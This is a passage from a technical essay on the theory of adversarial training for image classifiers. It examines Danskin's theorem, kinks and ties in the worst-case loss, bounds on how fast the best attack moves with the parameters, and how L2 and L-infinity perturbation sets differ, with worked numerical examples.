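Dividing by the gradient's length caused the overconfidence. Ordinary training with the same division reached 53.0% and fell to 21.4% after the rescaling. When DDi used the more usual gradient clipping, which shortens only very long gradients, its average confidence on adversarial examples dropped from 99.9% to 86.1%, about the same as the ordinary model's. So the apparent gain in text had little to do with the choice of descent direction. The CIFAR-10 gain may be real, but a repeat of that comparison should use the same normalisation for PGD and rescale the logits before attacking.

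### Do exact ties matter?

One objection is that exact ties almost never happen. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks of ReLU and max-pooling units form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen point has zero probability of being on one. The same argument applies to ties between attacks.

Ties may be common. A colour value that feeds only inactive ReLUs can take any allowed value without affecting the loss, so a whole family of attacks ties. These ties are harmless because the attacks also have the same gradient in θ. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) notes that Danskin's premises do not guarantee that the maximum φ has a gradient. It also proves a companion result, based on a theorem by Milgrom and Segal, that the gradients of φ and of the loss at a maximiser are equal wherever both exist. φ minus the loss at that attack is never negative and is zero at θ,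 so it has a minimum there and its gradient must vanish. All tied attacks therefore agree on the gradient wherever φ is differentiable. By a theorem of Rademacher, a locally Lipschitz function such as φ is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, so ties with conflicting gradients, the only harmful kind, are confined to a set of θ of measure zero.

However, training takes steps of finite length, and a step can cross a tie without starting on one. The two earlier attacks, with gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1), tie wherever θ₁ = 0. At (0.01, 0), just to the side of the tie, the first attack is the only maximiser, so its gradient is the exact gradient of φ. The table shows training from this point with a step size of 0.1, always against the current worst attack.

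| Steps taken | θ₁ | θ₂ | φ | Gradient for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.1 | 0.08 | (−2, 1) |
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.2 | −0.09 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.3 | −0.29 | (1, 1) |

The first step raises φ from 0.01 to 0.08, even though it uses the true gradient. In this example, a step of size γ raises φ whenever |θ₁| is less than γ/3. These parameters form a strip around the tie that narrows as γ shrinks but has positive measure for every γ.

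Minimising a maximum tends to drive the parameters towards ties, because each step lowers the loss of the worst attack and brings it closer to the loss of the second-worst. In the table, θ₁ keeps returning to values near zero.

The same table suggests why this may do little harm. After three steps θ is at (0.01, −0.3), exactly where three steps of the same size along the ideal direction (0, −1) would have taken it. Two of the steps used the gradient (1, 1) and one used (−2, 1), which matches the weights 2/3 and 1/3 of the shortest vector. As long as the steps keep two tied losses roughly level, the average of the gradients used must be at right angles to the difference between the two gradients, and the shortest vector is the only point on the segment between them for which this is true. Single-attack training can thus approximate DDi's direction over several steps, though with some bouncing.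 Cevher remarks that in practice the lack of descent does not seem to matter. This averaging is one plausible reason, though real networks have curved losses and many more attacks.

### Why the kinks of φ are V-shaped

Danskin's formula also restricts the shape of the kinks. Add up the derivatives of φ in two opposite directions:

φ′(θ; h) + φ′(θ; −h) = (the maximum of h · gᵢ) − (the minimum of h · gᵢ) ≥ 0

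On a line through θ in the direction h, the slope of φ is φ′(θ; h) just after θ and −φ′(θ; −h) just before it. These are the largest and smallest slopes along h among the tied attacks, so the slope can only jump upwards, by the difference between them. φ can therefore have a V-shaped kink, like that of |θ|, but not an upside-down V, like that of −|θ|. In the two-attack example, the slope along θ₁ jumps from −2 to +1 at the origin.

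If the loss is smooth in θ, there is a statement about the whole function as well. Suppose the gradient ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ) has the same Lipschitz constant L for every allowed attack. The descent lemma came from a parabola that lies above the loss, and the same condition supplies one below it:

ℓ(θ′, x + δ) ≥ ℓ(θ, x + δ) + ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ) · (θ′ − θ) − (L/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Adding (L/2)‖θ‖² to the loss for each attack cancels the negative square, leaving a function that lies above each of its tangents and is therefore convex. The added term is the same for every attack, so φ(θ) + (L/2)‖θ‖² is the maximum of these convex functions and is also convex. A function that becomes convex when such a quadratic term is added is called weakly convex. There are convergence guarantees for optimising functions in this class even without smoothness.

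For example, suppose two attacks have losses −(θ − 1)²/2 and −(θ + 1)²/2. Both losses curve downwards everywhere, with L = 1. Their maximum is |θ| − θ²/2 − 1/2, which has a V-shaped kink at θ = 0. Adding θ²/2 gives the convex function |θ| − 1/2.

Weak convexity also allows a stronger version of Danskin's theorem. The subdifferential of a convex function f at θ is the set of all slopes v for which f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ) at every θ′. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of the theorem in which, if the loss is convex in θ for each attack, the subdifferential of the maximum is the convex hull of the tied attacks' gradients. Neural network losses are not convex in θ, but the result applies to φ plus the parabola, and subtracting the parabola's gradient then gives the convex hull of the tied attacks' gradients for φ itself.

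The gradient at a single perfect attack is therefore always in the subdifferential of φ, even when a small step against it raises φ. If φ is convex, the definition of the subdifferential implies that a short enough step against any member moves the parameters closer to any given point where φ is lower. At the origin of the two-attack example, a step of size 0.1 along −(1, 1) raises φ from 0 to 0.1, but it also cuts the distance to (0, −1), where φ is −1, from 1 to about 0.91.

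None of this applies to the PGD loss ψ. For example, if PGD always returned the lower of two peaks, ψ would be the minimum of two losses, and its kinks would be upside-down Vs.

### ReLU networks and imperfect attacks

The kinks in a ReLU network's own loss violate the theorem's premises. For example, a single ReLU with weight θ, input 1 and target output 1 has squared error (1 − max(0, θ))². As θ increases through 0, the slope of this loss drops from 0 to −2, so adding a parabola cannot make it convex.

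For such cases, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a version of Danskin's theorem based on Frank Clarke's work on nonsmooth functions. The Clarke derivative of a locally Lipschitz function at a point, along a direction d, is the highest rate of increase along d at that point or arbitrarily close to it. The Clarke subdifferential is the set of vectors v for which v · d is at most that derivative for every direction d. For |θ| at zero, it is the interval from −1 to 1, the same as the convex subdifferential.

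The Clarke version requires less smoothness. The loss must have a directional derivative in θ, instead of a continuous gradient, and must be Lipschitz near each θ with the same constant for all attacks. It must also satisfy two semicontinuity conditions, which are weaker than continuity. The Clarke subdifferential of φ is then the convex hull of the Clarke subdifferentials of the loss at all the maximising attacks.

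But the loss must also be Clarke regular, meaning that its Clarke derivative equals its ordinary directional derivative everywhere. This premise is quite restrictive. The function max(0, θ) is regular, but the squared error above is not. At θ = 0, its ordinary derivative in the positive direction is −2, while its Clarke derivative is 0 because the function is flat at nearby negative points. Without regularity, the hull can be too large. If two attacks have losses 1 − |θ| and 1, then φ is constant and its only slope is 0, but at θ = 0 the hull is the whole interval from −1 to 1. So the Clarke version covers some ReLU networks but excludes others, including some very simple ones.

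Every version of the theorem requires optimal attacks. When PGD finds only a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues restrict the attacker to a smaller set S′ in which that maximum is the best attack, then apply the theorem to S′. If it is the only best attack in S′, the update lowers the worst loss within S′, but the worst loss over the full set can still rise. In the first step of the table above, the loss of the attack in use falls from 0.01 to −0.19, while φ rises to 0.08.

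A local maximum can also contribute no gradient, as in the earlier example with the loss max(θx′, 0)². That example has a network with one ReLU, a single training input of 0 with target 0, and a budget of 1. At θ = 1, the only subgradient of φ is 2. The attack x′ = 0 meets the first-order conditions for a maximum, so checking the input gradient cannot rule it out. But the loss gradient in θ at this attack is 0, which is not in the subdifferential of φ.

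DDi would be vulnerable here too. Suppose two PGD runs return x′ = 1 and x′ = 0. Their gradients in θ are 2 and 0, and the shortest vector in the hull is 0, so DDi gives no descent direction, even though a single step against the better attack would have lowered φ. The shortest vector is the right choice only among attacks that actually tie, so an implementation would have to compare the losses first and discard the attacks whose loss is clearly lower than the highest one.

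## When the attack follows the parameters and when it switches

Danskin's theorem gives the slope of φ at one setting of the parameters θ. Whether φ is smooth depends on how that slope changes between settings, and the best attack may change too. If a small change in θ always moves the best attack by a proportionally small amount, φ has no kink. If a small change instead makes a distant attack with a different gradient the best one, φ has a kink at the value of θ where the switch happens.

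### A bound on the change in the gradient

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, derived a widely used bound from two assumptions about the ordinary loss:

- if θ changes and the input stays the same, the gradient ∇θ ℓ changes by at most C_θθ times the change in θ;
- if the input changes and θ stays the same, ∇θ ℓ changes by at most C_θx times the change in the input.

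Let δ₁ be the best attack at θ₁ and δ₂ the best attack at θ₂. Adding and subtracting the gradient for parameters θ₂ and attack δ₁ splits the change into two parts:

∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂) = [ ∇θ ℓ(θ₁, x + δ₁) − ∇θ ℓ(θ₂, x + δ₁) ] + [ ∇θ ℓ(θ₂, x + δ₁) − ∇θ ℓ(θ₂, x + δ₂) ]

Only the parameters change in the first bracket, so its length is at most C_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Only the attack changes in the second, so its length is at most C_θx‖δ₁ − δ₂‖. Both attacks have size at most ε, so they are at most 2ε apart, and

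‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ C_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εC_θx

At a kink, where φ has no gradient, the bound holds for any subgradient. It also holds for the average over all training inputs.

The constant C_θx has to use the same norm as the budget. Two opposite corners of the L-infinity box around a CIFAR-10 image are 2ε apart in the L-infinity norm but about 111ε apart in the L2 norm. The constant per unit of L-infinity distance can therefore be up to 55 times the constant per unit of L2 distance, so we can't tell from ε alone which of two norms allows the larger change.

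The term 2εC_θx does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂. Liu and colleagues sketch a case where this matters, with the loss log(1 + e^(θx)) and the input x = 1. The attacker wants θx to be large, so the best attack is +ε for positive θ and −ε for negative θ. At θ = 0, the slope of φ jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.6, the slope rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and with ε = 1.2, from −0.1 to 1.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is half the input at θ = 0, so C_θx is 1/2 there and 2εC_θx equals ε, the size of the jump. Liu and colleagues note that the bound can hold with equality only if the two attacks are 2ε apart, as they are here.

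### Why the bound does not prove a kink

Liu and colleagues inferred from the bound that the gradient of φ can change discontinuously. Kanai and colleagues object that an upper bound with a constant term cannot show this. For example, θ² is smooth, but its gradient also satisfies such a bound, since it changes by exactly 2|θ₁ − θ₂|, which is less than 2|θ₁ − θ₂| + 100. Proving nonsmoothness requires a lower bound on the change in gradient, which shows that some pairs of parameters get arbitrarily close while their gradients stay relatively far apart.

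The objection doesn't affect a second argument by Liu and colleagues. Suppose that, arbitrarily close to θ₁, there are parameters whose best attack is more than some fixed distance from δ₁, and that different inputs give different gradients in θ. Then the gradient of φ is discontinuous at θ₁. At such a point δ₁ always ties with another attack, because the distant attacks have a limit that is also a best attack at θ₁. The argument is sound, but its premise is that the attack switches. Whether this happens on real networks is an empirical question.

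Later papers have repeated the weaker inference. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, study attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels. They make their assumptions about the logits instead of the loss, and they conclude that the adversarial loss is no longer smooth because their bound has a constant term, C_θx‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the logits in θ. But 4L stays positive even with a budget of zero, when both attacks are zero and φ is the ordinary loss on clean images. That loss is smooth under the same assumptions, so the 4L comes from the way they prove the bound. Liu and colleagues' version for ReLU networks also has constants that remain at a budget of zero, but those come from kinks in the network itself.

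*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) also describes the adversarial loss as nonsmooth even when the standard loss is smooth. This is true for some losses but not all.

The bound can still be used to limit the gap between training and test loss. This requires only an upper bound, so the objection from Kanai and colleagues does not apply. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*. They call a function η-approximately smooth if its gradient changes by at most a constant times the change in θ, plus η. Ordinary smoothness is the case η = 0, and the adversarial loss satisfies the definition with η = 2εC_θx. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) uses the same idea for decentralized training.

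### An attack with limited speed

The constant term came from replacing ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ with its largest possible value. Kanai and colleagues' Lemma 1 keeps the distance and assumes that the best attack δ*(θ) is Lipschitz in the parameters:

‖δ*(θ₁) − δ*(θ₂)‖ ≤ K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

The number K is a speed limit, the furthest the attack can move per unit of movement in θ. The second bracket is now at most C_θx K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, so

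‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ (C_θθ + C_θx K)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

and φ is smooth.

This derivation assumes that φ has a gradient, which may fail at a tie. A remark in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026), a paper on optimising several objectives in order of priority, justifies this assumption when the attack moves continuously. If we can choose a subgradient of a convex function at every point of an open set so that the choice varies continuously, then the function has only one subgradient at each of those points. As we saw, φ becomes convex when we add a suitable parabola, and the gradient at a best attack is always a subgradient of φ. If the attack moves continuously, these gradients provide such a choice, so φ has a gradient even at a tie.

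A switch between attacks does not always make the maximized loss φ nonsmooth. With the loss θ² + δ² and δ between −1 and 1, the attacks δ = 1 and δ = −1 both maximize the loss at every θ. A search could alternate between them as θ changes, but φ(θ) = θ² + 1 is smooth because the loss has the same gradient in θ at both attacks.

The best attack can also change continuously with θ but at an unbounded rate. For the loss θδ − δ⁴/4, with θ and δ both between −1 and 1, the best attack is the cube root of θ, and the exact loss is φ(θ) = (3/4)|θ|^(4/3). This loss has no kink, but it is not smooth, because its slope changes infinitely fast at θ = 0.

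### How fast a peak moves

Lemma 4 of Kanai and colleagues gives a condition that limits how fast the attack can move as the parameters change. The lemma assumes that the best attack δ* lies strictly inside the allowed set and that the loss has continuous second derivatives. It also assumes that the loss curves downwards at δ* with curvature at least c > 0 in every direction, which means that every eigenvalue of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in δ at δ*, is at most −c. Distances are in the L2 norm. The argument has four steps.

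1. At a maximum inside the set the input gradient is zero: ∇δ ℓ(θ, x + δ*) = 0.
2. When θ changes, the peak has to move so that this gradient stays zero. Differentiating the equation in θ gives M + H · (dδ*/dθ) = 0, where M contains the mixed second derivatives and describes how the input gradient responds to θ.
3. Since H has no zero eigenvalue, we can solve for the motion: dδ*/dθ = −H⁻¹M. The implicit function theorem guarantees that for every θ nearby there is exactly one such peak near δ*, and that it moves smoothly.
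4. The matrix H⁻¹ stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/c, and M by a factor of at most C_θx. The peak's speed is therefore at most C_θx/c.

When a change in θ shifts the gradient at a sharp peak, the peak moves only slightly, because a small move away from it creates a large opposing gradient. The same shift moves a broad, flat peak much further.

The motion also adds a term to the second derivatives of φ. Differentiating ∇φ(θ) = ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ*(θ)) once more gives

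∇²φ = ∇²θθ ℓ + Mᵀ(dδ*/dθ) = ∇²θθ ℓ − MᵀH⁻¹M

The first term is the curvature with the attack held fixed. H has only negative eigenvalues, so the second term, with its minus sign, never lowers the curvature in any direction and can raise it by up to C_θx²/c. When θ moves in either direction, the attacker adjusts, which makes the worst loss higher than the loss at the old attack. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix, so measuring it with the attacks frozen, as Feng and Paudice do, can underestimate the sharpness of φ at a point like this but not overestimate it.

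If the best attack lies on the boundary of the set, the input gradient need not be zero, so step 1 fails and the shape of the boundary matters too.

### Flatter in the input, less smooth in the parameters

When c is small, the attack can move quickly and the extra curvature can be large. Kanai and colleagues conclude that a loss which is flatter in the input can be less smooth in the parameters. This complicates adversarial training, which tries to keep the loss from rising near the training inputs.

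For example, take the loss θδ − cδ²/2 with δ between −1 and 1. While |θ| is at most c, the best attack is δ* = θ/c and φ(θ) = θ²/(2c). Beyond that the attack stays at the end of the interval, and φ(θ) = |θ| − c/2. The slope of φ goes from −1 to 1 whatever the value of c, but the distance over which it does so depends on c:

| c | The slope of φ goes from −1 to 1 between | Curvature of φ in that range |
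|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ = −1 and θ = 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | θ = −0.01 and θ = 0.01 | 100 |
| 0 | θ = 0 only | None, because φ has a kink |

In the last row, the loss is θδ and φ is |θ|, which is the counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' corollary. With ε = 1 and C_θx = 1, Liu and colleagues' constant 2εC_θx is 2 in every row, which equals the total change in slope. The constant limits the total change but not how suddenly it happens.

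Flattening the loss doesn't always make φ less smooth. If we multiply the whole loss by 0.1, both c and C_θx fall by a factor of ten, so the bound on the peak's speed, C_θx/c, stays the same and the bound on the extra curvature, C_θx²/c, falls by a factor of ten. φ can become less smooth when c falls much faster than C_θx. Even then, C_θx/c is only an upper bound, so Kanai and colleagues' own objection applies to it. A peak that is very flat in one direction won't move that way if changes in θ push it only in other directions.

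### Two peaks

Lemma 4 follows one peak. If the loss is strongly concave over the whole allowed set, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, there is only one peak to follow. Xiao and colleagues note that φ is then smooth, but also that the loss is not strongly concave in practice. When there are two peaks, the lemma can hold at both of them and φ can still have a kink. A simple example is

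ℓ(θ, δ) = −4(δ² − 1/4)² + θδ, with δ between −1 and 1

At θ = 0 the loss has two peaks of height 0, at δ = −1/2 and δ = 1/2, and a valley at δ = 0, where it is −1/4. The second derivative in δ is 4 − 48δ², which is −8 at both peaks. So c = 8 and C_θx = 1, and both peaks move to the right at a speed of 1/8 as θ increases.

As θ increases, the right-hand peak also rises at a rate of 1/2 and the left-hand peak falls at the same rate. The best attack is therefore near −1/2 for negative θ and near 1/2 for positive θ, and it switches at θ = 0. In the plot, stars mark φ and circles mark the height of the lower peak.

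```
 0.5 |   *                                   *
 0.4 |      *                             *
 0.3 |          *                     *
 0.2 |             *               *
 0.1 |                 *       *
 0.0 |                     *
-0.1 |                 o       o
-0.2 |            o                 o
-0.3 |        o                         o
       +---------+---------+---------+---------+
      -1       -0.5        0        0.5        1
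                           θ
```

Near θ = 0, φ(θ) is approximately |θ|/2 + θ²/16. The first term comes from the switch between attacks and the second from the peaks' motion. At θ = 0, the slope of φ jumps from −1/2 to 1/2, and this jump of 1 equals C_θx times the distance between the two attacks. Liu and colleagues' constant, 2εC_θx, is twice as large because it covers the case where the attacks are at opposite ends of the interval.

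As θ becomes more negative, the right-hand peak flattens and moves faster until it merges with the valley and disappears. The table follows the peak from right to left.

| θ | Position of right-hand peak | Its speed | Its loss | φ(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.554 | 0.09 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| 0.25 | 0.529 | 0.11 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.465 | 0.16 | −0.121 | 0.129 |
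| −0.5 | 0.419 | 0.23 | −0.232 | 0.264 |
| −0.75 | 0.326 | 0.92 | −0.327 | 0.405 |
| −1 | None | – | – | 0.552 |

As θ falls past zero, the left-hand peak becomes the higher one and φ has a kink, but a search following the right-hand peak would stay on it. The right-hand peak disappears at about θ = −0.77, where its curvature reaches zero. The search would then have to cross to the left-hand peak, so its attack would jump from 0.29 to −0.58 and its loss from −0.33 to 0.42. φ stays smooth there because the left-hand peak was already the higher one. So the PGD loss ψ can be smooth at a kink in φ and can jump where φ is smooth.

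The distance θ must move before the best attack switches depends on how close the peaks are in height. If the best attack leads another by a loss of Δ, and the two attacks are never more than D apart as θ changes, the lead changes by at most C_θx D per unit of movement in θ. So θ must move at least Δ/(C_θx D) before the attacks tie. At θ = 0.25 in the example, the lead is about 0.25 and the attacks are about 1 apart, so the bound gives almost exactly the true distance to the switch. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around an image, the final losses fell in a narrow range. If many of those endpoints were separate peaks, the leads among them were small, and the bound would not rule out a switch after a very small training step.

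### Testing for switches in trained networks

Liu and colleagues looked for abrupt changes of attack in networks they had trained adversarially. They shifted a trained network's parameters θ to θ + av and θ − av, where v is a unit vector and a is the size of the shift. They attacked every training image with PGD at both settings and computed the cosine similarity of the two attacks, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They averaged this over the training set and repeated each experiment four times to allow for PGD's random start.

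They chose v in two ways. One was a random direction. The other was the sharpest direction, the eigenvector of the loss's second-derivative matrix with the largest eigenvalue. On CIFAR-10 the results were very different:

- Along a random direction, the attacks stayed very similar and the network's error under attack did not change as a increased.
- Along the sharpest direction, the attacks became much less similar and the error under attack rose sharply.

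MNIST networks showed the same pattern. For these networks, Liu and colleagues plotted the similarity only while robust accuracy on the training set was above 70%, because below that they no longer considered the parameters close to the original ones.

The experiment shows that PGD's attacks depend strongly on the parameters in at least one direction, and that the loss also curves strongly in that direction. An analysis that treats the attacks as fixed would miss this. The experiment is weaker evidence for switching.

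A fall in similarity at a finite distance can come from either a jump or fast continuous motion. In the loss θδ − cδ²/2 with c = 0.01, the attacks at θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 are opposite, with a cosine similarity of −1, but the attack moves continuously between them and φ is smooth. A similarity that stays below 1 however small a becomes, with the random start held fixed, would be evidence of a jump.

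The average also doesn't show how much the attack on each image changed. An average similarity of 0.8 could mean that every attack has turned by 37 degrees, or that 90% of the attacks are unchanged and 10% have reversed, and only the second would suggest large switches. If both attacks on an image are corners of the L-infinity box, a similarity of 0.8 means that 10% of the entries have changed sign. Those entries may have little effect on the loss or its gradient in θ.

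The comparison between the two directions is not quite fair either. With so many parameters, a step in a random direction hardly changes what the network does, as the constant error shows, while a step of the same length along the sharpest direction makes the network considerably worse. Attacks on networks that behave differently are likely to differ, even if no attack switches on the way. The sharpest direction could also be sharp mainly because of the ordinary curvature ∇²θθ ℓ, with the changes in the attacks as a side effect.

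The attacks in the experiment come from PGD, so they may not be true maxima. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of size ε/4, enough to cross the whole box. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it took 50 steps of size 0.01, which cover 0.5 in a box 0.8 wide, so an attack could still depend on where it started. The similarity can fall because PGD reaches a different local maximum, even if the best attack has barely moved. It can also stay high after the best attack has switched, if PGD follows the same local maximum at both settings. A search on the right-hand side of the two-peak example would do this around θ = 0.

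Mądry and colleagues found that attacks from different random starts on the same network were nearly at right angles. The very high baseline similarity along random directions therefore suggests either that the two runs in each pair shared a start or that the attacks on these networks depended much less on the start. If the starts were independent, part of any fall in similarity could come from them rather than from the change in θ.

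The test would be more informative if it also evaluated each attack at the other setting of the parameters, which would take little extra compute. If the attack found at θ + av gives a higher loss at θ − av than the attack PGD found there, then PGD missed a better attack, and the low similarity of the pair is no evidence that the best attack switched. If each attack gives a clearly higher loss than the other at the setting where it was found, their order has reversed. That would be better evidence of a switch, though a third attack that PGD never found could still be the best at both settings.

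## How the shape of the perturbation set matters

Lemma 4's bound on how fast an attack moves applies to attacks strictly inside the allowed set. On a linear classifier, the best attack always lies on the boundary, because a longer step in the same direction raises the loss. How an attack on the boundary moves depends partly on the shape of the set.

### The best attack on a linear classifier

Take a classifier that predicts the sign of θ · x, with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and the loss

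ℓ(θ, x + δ) = log(1 + exp(−yθ · (x + δ)))

The loss increases with −yθ · δ, so the attacker only has to make this sum as large as possible.

With an L2 budget, −yθ · δ can't exceed ‖θ‖₂‖δ‖₂, and so it can't exceed ε‖θ‖₂. The attack δ = −yεθ/‖θ‖₂ reaches this value. With an L-infinity budget, each entry contributes −yθᵢδᵢ independently of the others, which is at most ε times the size of θᵢ. The attack δ = −yε sign(θ), a corner of the box, reaches the maximum in every entry at once, and the total is ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The exact adversarial losses are therefore

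L2: φ(θ) = log(1 + exp(−yθ · x + ε‖θ‖₂))

L-infinity: φ(θ) = log(1 + exp(−yθ · x + ε‖θ‖₁))

Feng and Paudice start from the second formula, and their result on training that keeps oscillating is specific to the L-infinity norm.

As θ rotates, the L2 attack moves continuously along the sphere, while the L-infinity attack stays at its corner until a weight changes sign. For example, with ε = 0.1 and y = 1, changing θ from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) moves the L2 attack from about (−0.1, −0.001) to (−0.1, 0.001), a distance of 0.002. The same change moves the L-infinity attack from (−0.1, −0.1) to (−0.1, 0.1), a distance of 0.2. If the second weight changed from 0.0001 to −0.0001 instead, the L2 attack would move 0.00002 and the L-infinity attack would still move 0.2.

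Kanai and colleagues state both patterns as lemmas. By Lemma 2, if ‖θ‖₂ is at least θ_min > 0 at both settings, the L2 attack satisfies

‖δ*(θ₁) − δ*(θ₂)‖ ≤ (ε/θ_min) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

In the example, the bound gives 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, almost exactly the distance the attack moved. Away from θ = 0, the L2 loss is smooth with constant C_θθ + εC_θx/θ_min. By Lemma 3, the L-infinity attack doesn't move if every weight keeps its sign, and it isn't Lipschitz across a change of sign. The L-infinity loss therefore has the smaller constant C_θθ, but only within a region where no weight changes sign.

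The formula shows that φ has a kink where θᵢ passes through zero. The jump in the attack alone wouldn't prove this, as the loss θ² + δ² showed. At the kink, the slope of φ in θᵢ jumps by 2ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class under attack. With a budget of 8/255, this change in slope is at most 0.063 for any one weight, and it shrinks as the model becomes more robust.

The L2 loss has its only kink at θ = 0, where φ equals log 2, or about 0.69. If training starts below that value and the loss never rises, it can't reach the kink. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights per score, so the L-infinity loss has kinks on 3,072 hyperplanes. Although these hyperplanes also have measure zero, a training run crosses one whenever a weight changes sign, while it is very unlikely to hit a single point.

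### Why a round set steadies the attack

Lemma 2 is a special case of a result about curved sets. *Convergence of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Hough, 2026) defines an α-strongly convex set by the room around the segment between any two of its points. If the points are a distance D apart, the set must contain a ball of radius αD²/8 centered at their midpoint. An L2 ball of radius ε satisfies this with α = 1/ε. A box doesn't satisfy it for any positive α, because the midpoint of two different points on the same face is also on that face, so no ball centered there fits inside the box.

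For two linear functions with coefficients p and q, a lemma in *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (2018) bounds the distance between the two maximisers over such a set by

2‖p − q‖ / ( α(‖p‖ + ‖q‖) )

For the L2 ball this is Lemma 2 with the average length of the two weight vectors in place of θ_min.

### The plotted loss surfaces

Kanai and colleagues plotted the loss for a single input, x = (−1, 1) with y = 1, as two weights varied from −2 to 2. The perturbation budget was 0.6 in either norm. For the linear model, the L2 surface has a kink at the origin and the L-infinity surface has kinks along both axes. The loss is continuous at these kinks and only its gradient jumps, although the paper calls the loss "not continuous" there. At θ = (1, 0), for example, the formula gives a slope in θ₂ that jumps from −1.33 to −0.33 under the L-infinity budget as θ₂ increases through zero.

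They then passed the score u = θ · (x + δ) through the swish function, u/(1 + e^(−u)), and used PGD to find the attacks. The L2 surface was again smooth over a larger area. But the L-infinity surface was also smooth where θ₁ > 1 and θ₂ < −1, which wouldn't be expected from the linear model, since the box has the same corners in both cases.

Swish has its minimum at u ≈ −1.28, which gives the highest possible loss, about 0.84. The surface is smooth in this part of the plot because the attacker can reach that u exactly whenever θ₁ − θ₂ is between 0.8 and 3.2, which makes φ constant, and above 3.2 the best attack stays at one corner. Kanai and colleagues instead explain the smoothness by Lemma 4, because the best attack there can lie inside the box. Lemma 4 doesn't apply, however, because it requires the loss to curve downward in every direction. The loss depends on δ only through u, so it is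 flat along a line of attacks with the same u.

### L2 attacks on the surface of the ball

For nonlinear models, Lemma 5 of Kanai and colleagues covers L2 attacks on the boundary. The argument resembles that of Lemma 4.

1. At the best attack, the input gradient points straight outward: ∇δ ℓ = μδ/ε, where μ is the gradient's length. Any sideways component would let the attacker improve by sliding along the sphere.
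2. This equation and ‖δ‖₂ = ε together give d + 1 equations for d + 1 unknowns, the d entries of δ and the number μ.
3. The matrix of derivatives of this system is the bordered Hessian, which combines the curvature of the loss with that of the norm. If its smallest singular value is at least c > 0, the implicit function theorem gives a nearby solution that moves smoothly with θ, at a speed of at most C_θx/c.

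The sphere supplies some of the curvature. Along its surface, the relevant second derivative is the second derivative of the loss, minus μ/ε. A linear score has no curvature, but its gradient has length ‖θ‖₂, so the sphere contributes curvature ‖θ‖₂/ε. The attack therefore moves at a speed of at most ε/‖θ‖₂, as in Lemma 2.

This weakens Kanai and colleagues' warning that flattening the loss with respect to the input can make c small in Lemma 5 as well as in Lemma 4. On the sphere, the attack stays steady even when the loss has no curvature, provided the input gradient is not too small compared with how fast it changes with θ.

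Lemma 5 also follows only one peak, so a round set doesn't rule out switching. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, study linear regression with squared error. With a single input x and target y, their formula for the exact L2 loss becomes

φ(θ) = ( |θ · x − y| + ε‖θ‖₂ )²

The L2 loss has a kink wherever θ · x = y, in addition to the one at the origin, which the paper names as the only place where the loss isn't smooth. When θ · x = y, pushing the prediction up or down increases the loss equally, so the two best attacks are at opposite ends of the ball, and the gradient of φ jumps by 4ε‖θ‖₂ times x. Lemma 5 holds at each attack separately. This kink is harder to avoid than the one at the origin because it lies exactly where the model fits the unaltered input.

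### The box as separate constraints

The proof of Lemma 5 needs second derivatives of the norm, but the L-infinity norm doesn't have them where two entries tie for the largest absolute value. At a corner of the box, all the entries tie. Kanai and colleagues say the missing derivatives make it difficult to prove that L-infinity attacks are Lipschitz, and they take this as a further sign that the constraint causes nonsmoothness.

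However, this proof can fail even when the attack doesn't jump. In the paper's Lemma 3, for example, the attack on a linear classifier is at a corner of the box, where the norm has a kink, but it doesn't move as long as the signs of the weights stay the same. We can also describe the box without the norm, using two constraints per entry, δᵢ ≤ ε and −δᵢ ≤ ε. These constraints are linear, so they have derivatives of every order.

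Robinson (1978) warns in *Strongly Regular Generalized Equations* that the way a problem is written can affect its stability. His example minimises x₁/2 + max(|x₁|, |x₂|). Replacing the maximum with linear constraints adds a third variable, and all four constraints bind at the solution, although there are only three variables. The rewritten problem is unstable under small changes to its constraints, while the original is stable under changes to its coefficients. The attack problem avoids this because an entry can't be at both of its limits, so at most d constraints bind for d entries.

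To apply the standard theory, sort the entries of the best attack into three kinds:

- free entries, strictly between their limits, where the input gradient is zero;
- pressed entries, at a limit, where the input gradient pushes outward;
- idle entries, at a limit, where the input gradient is zero.

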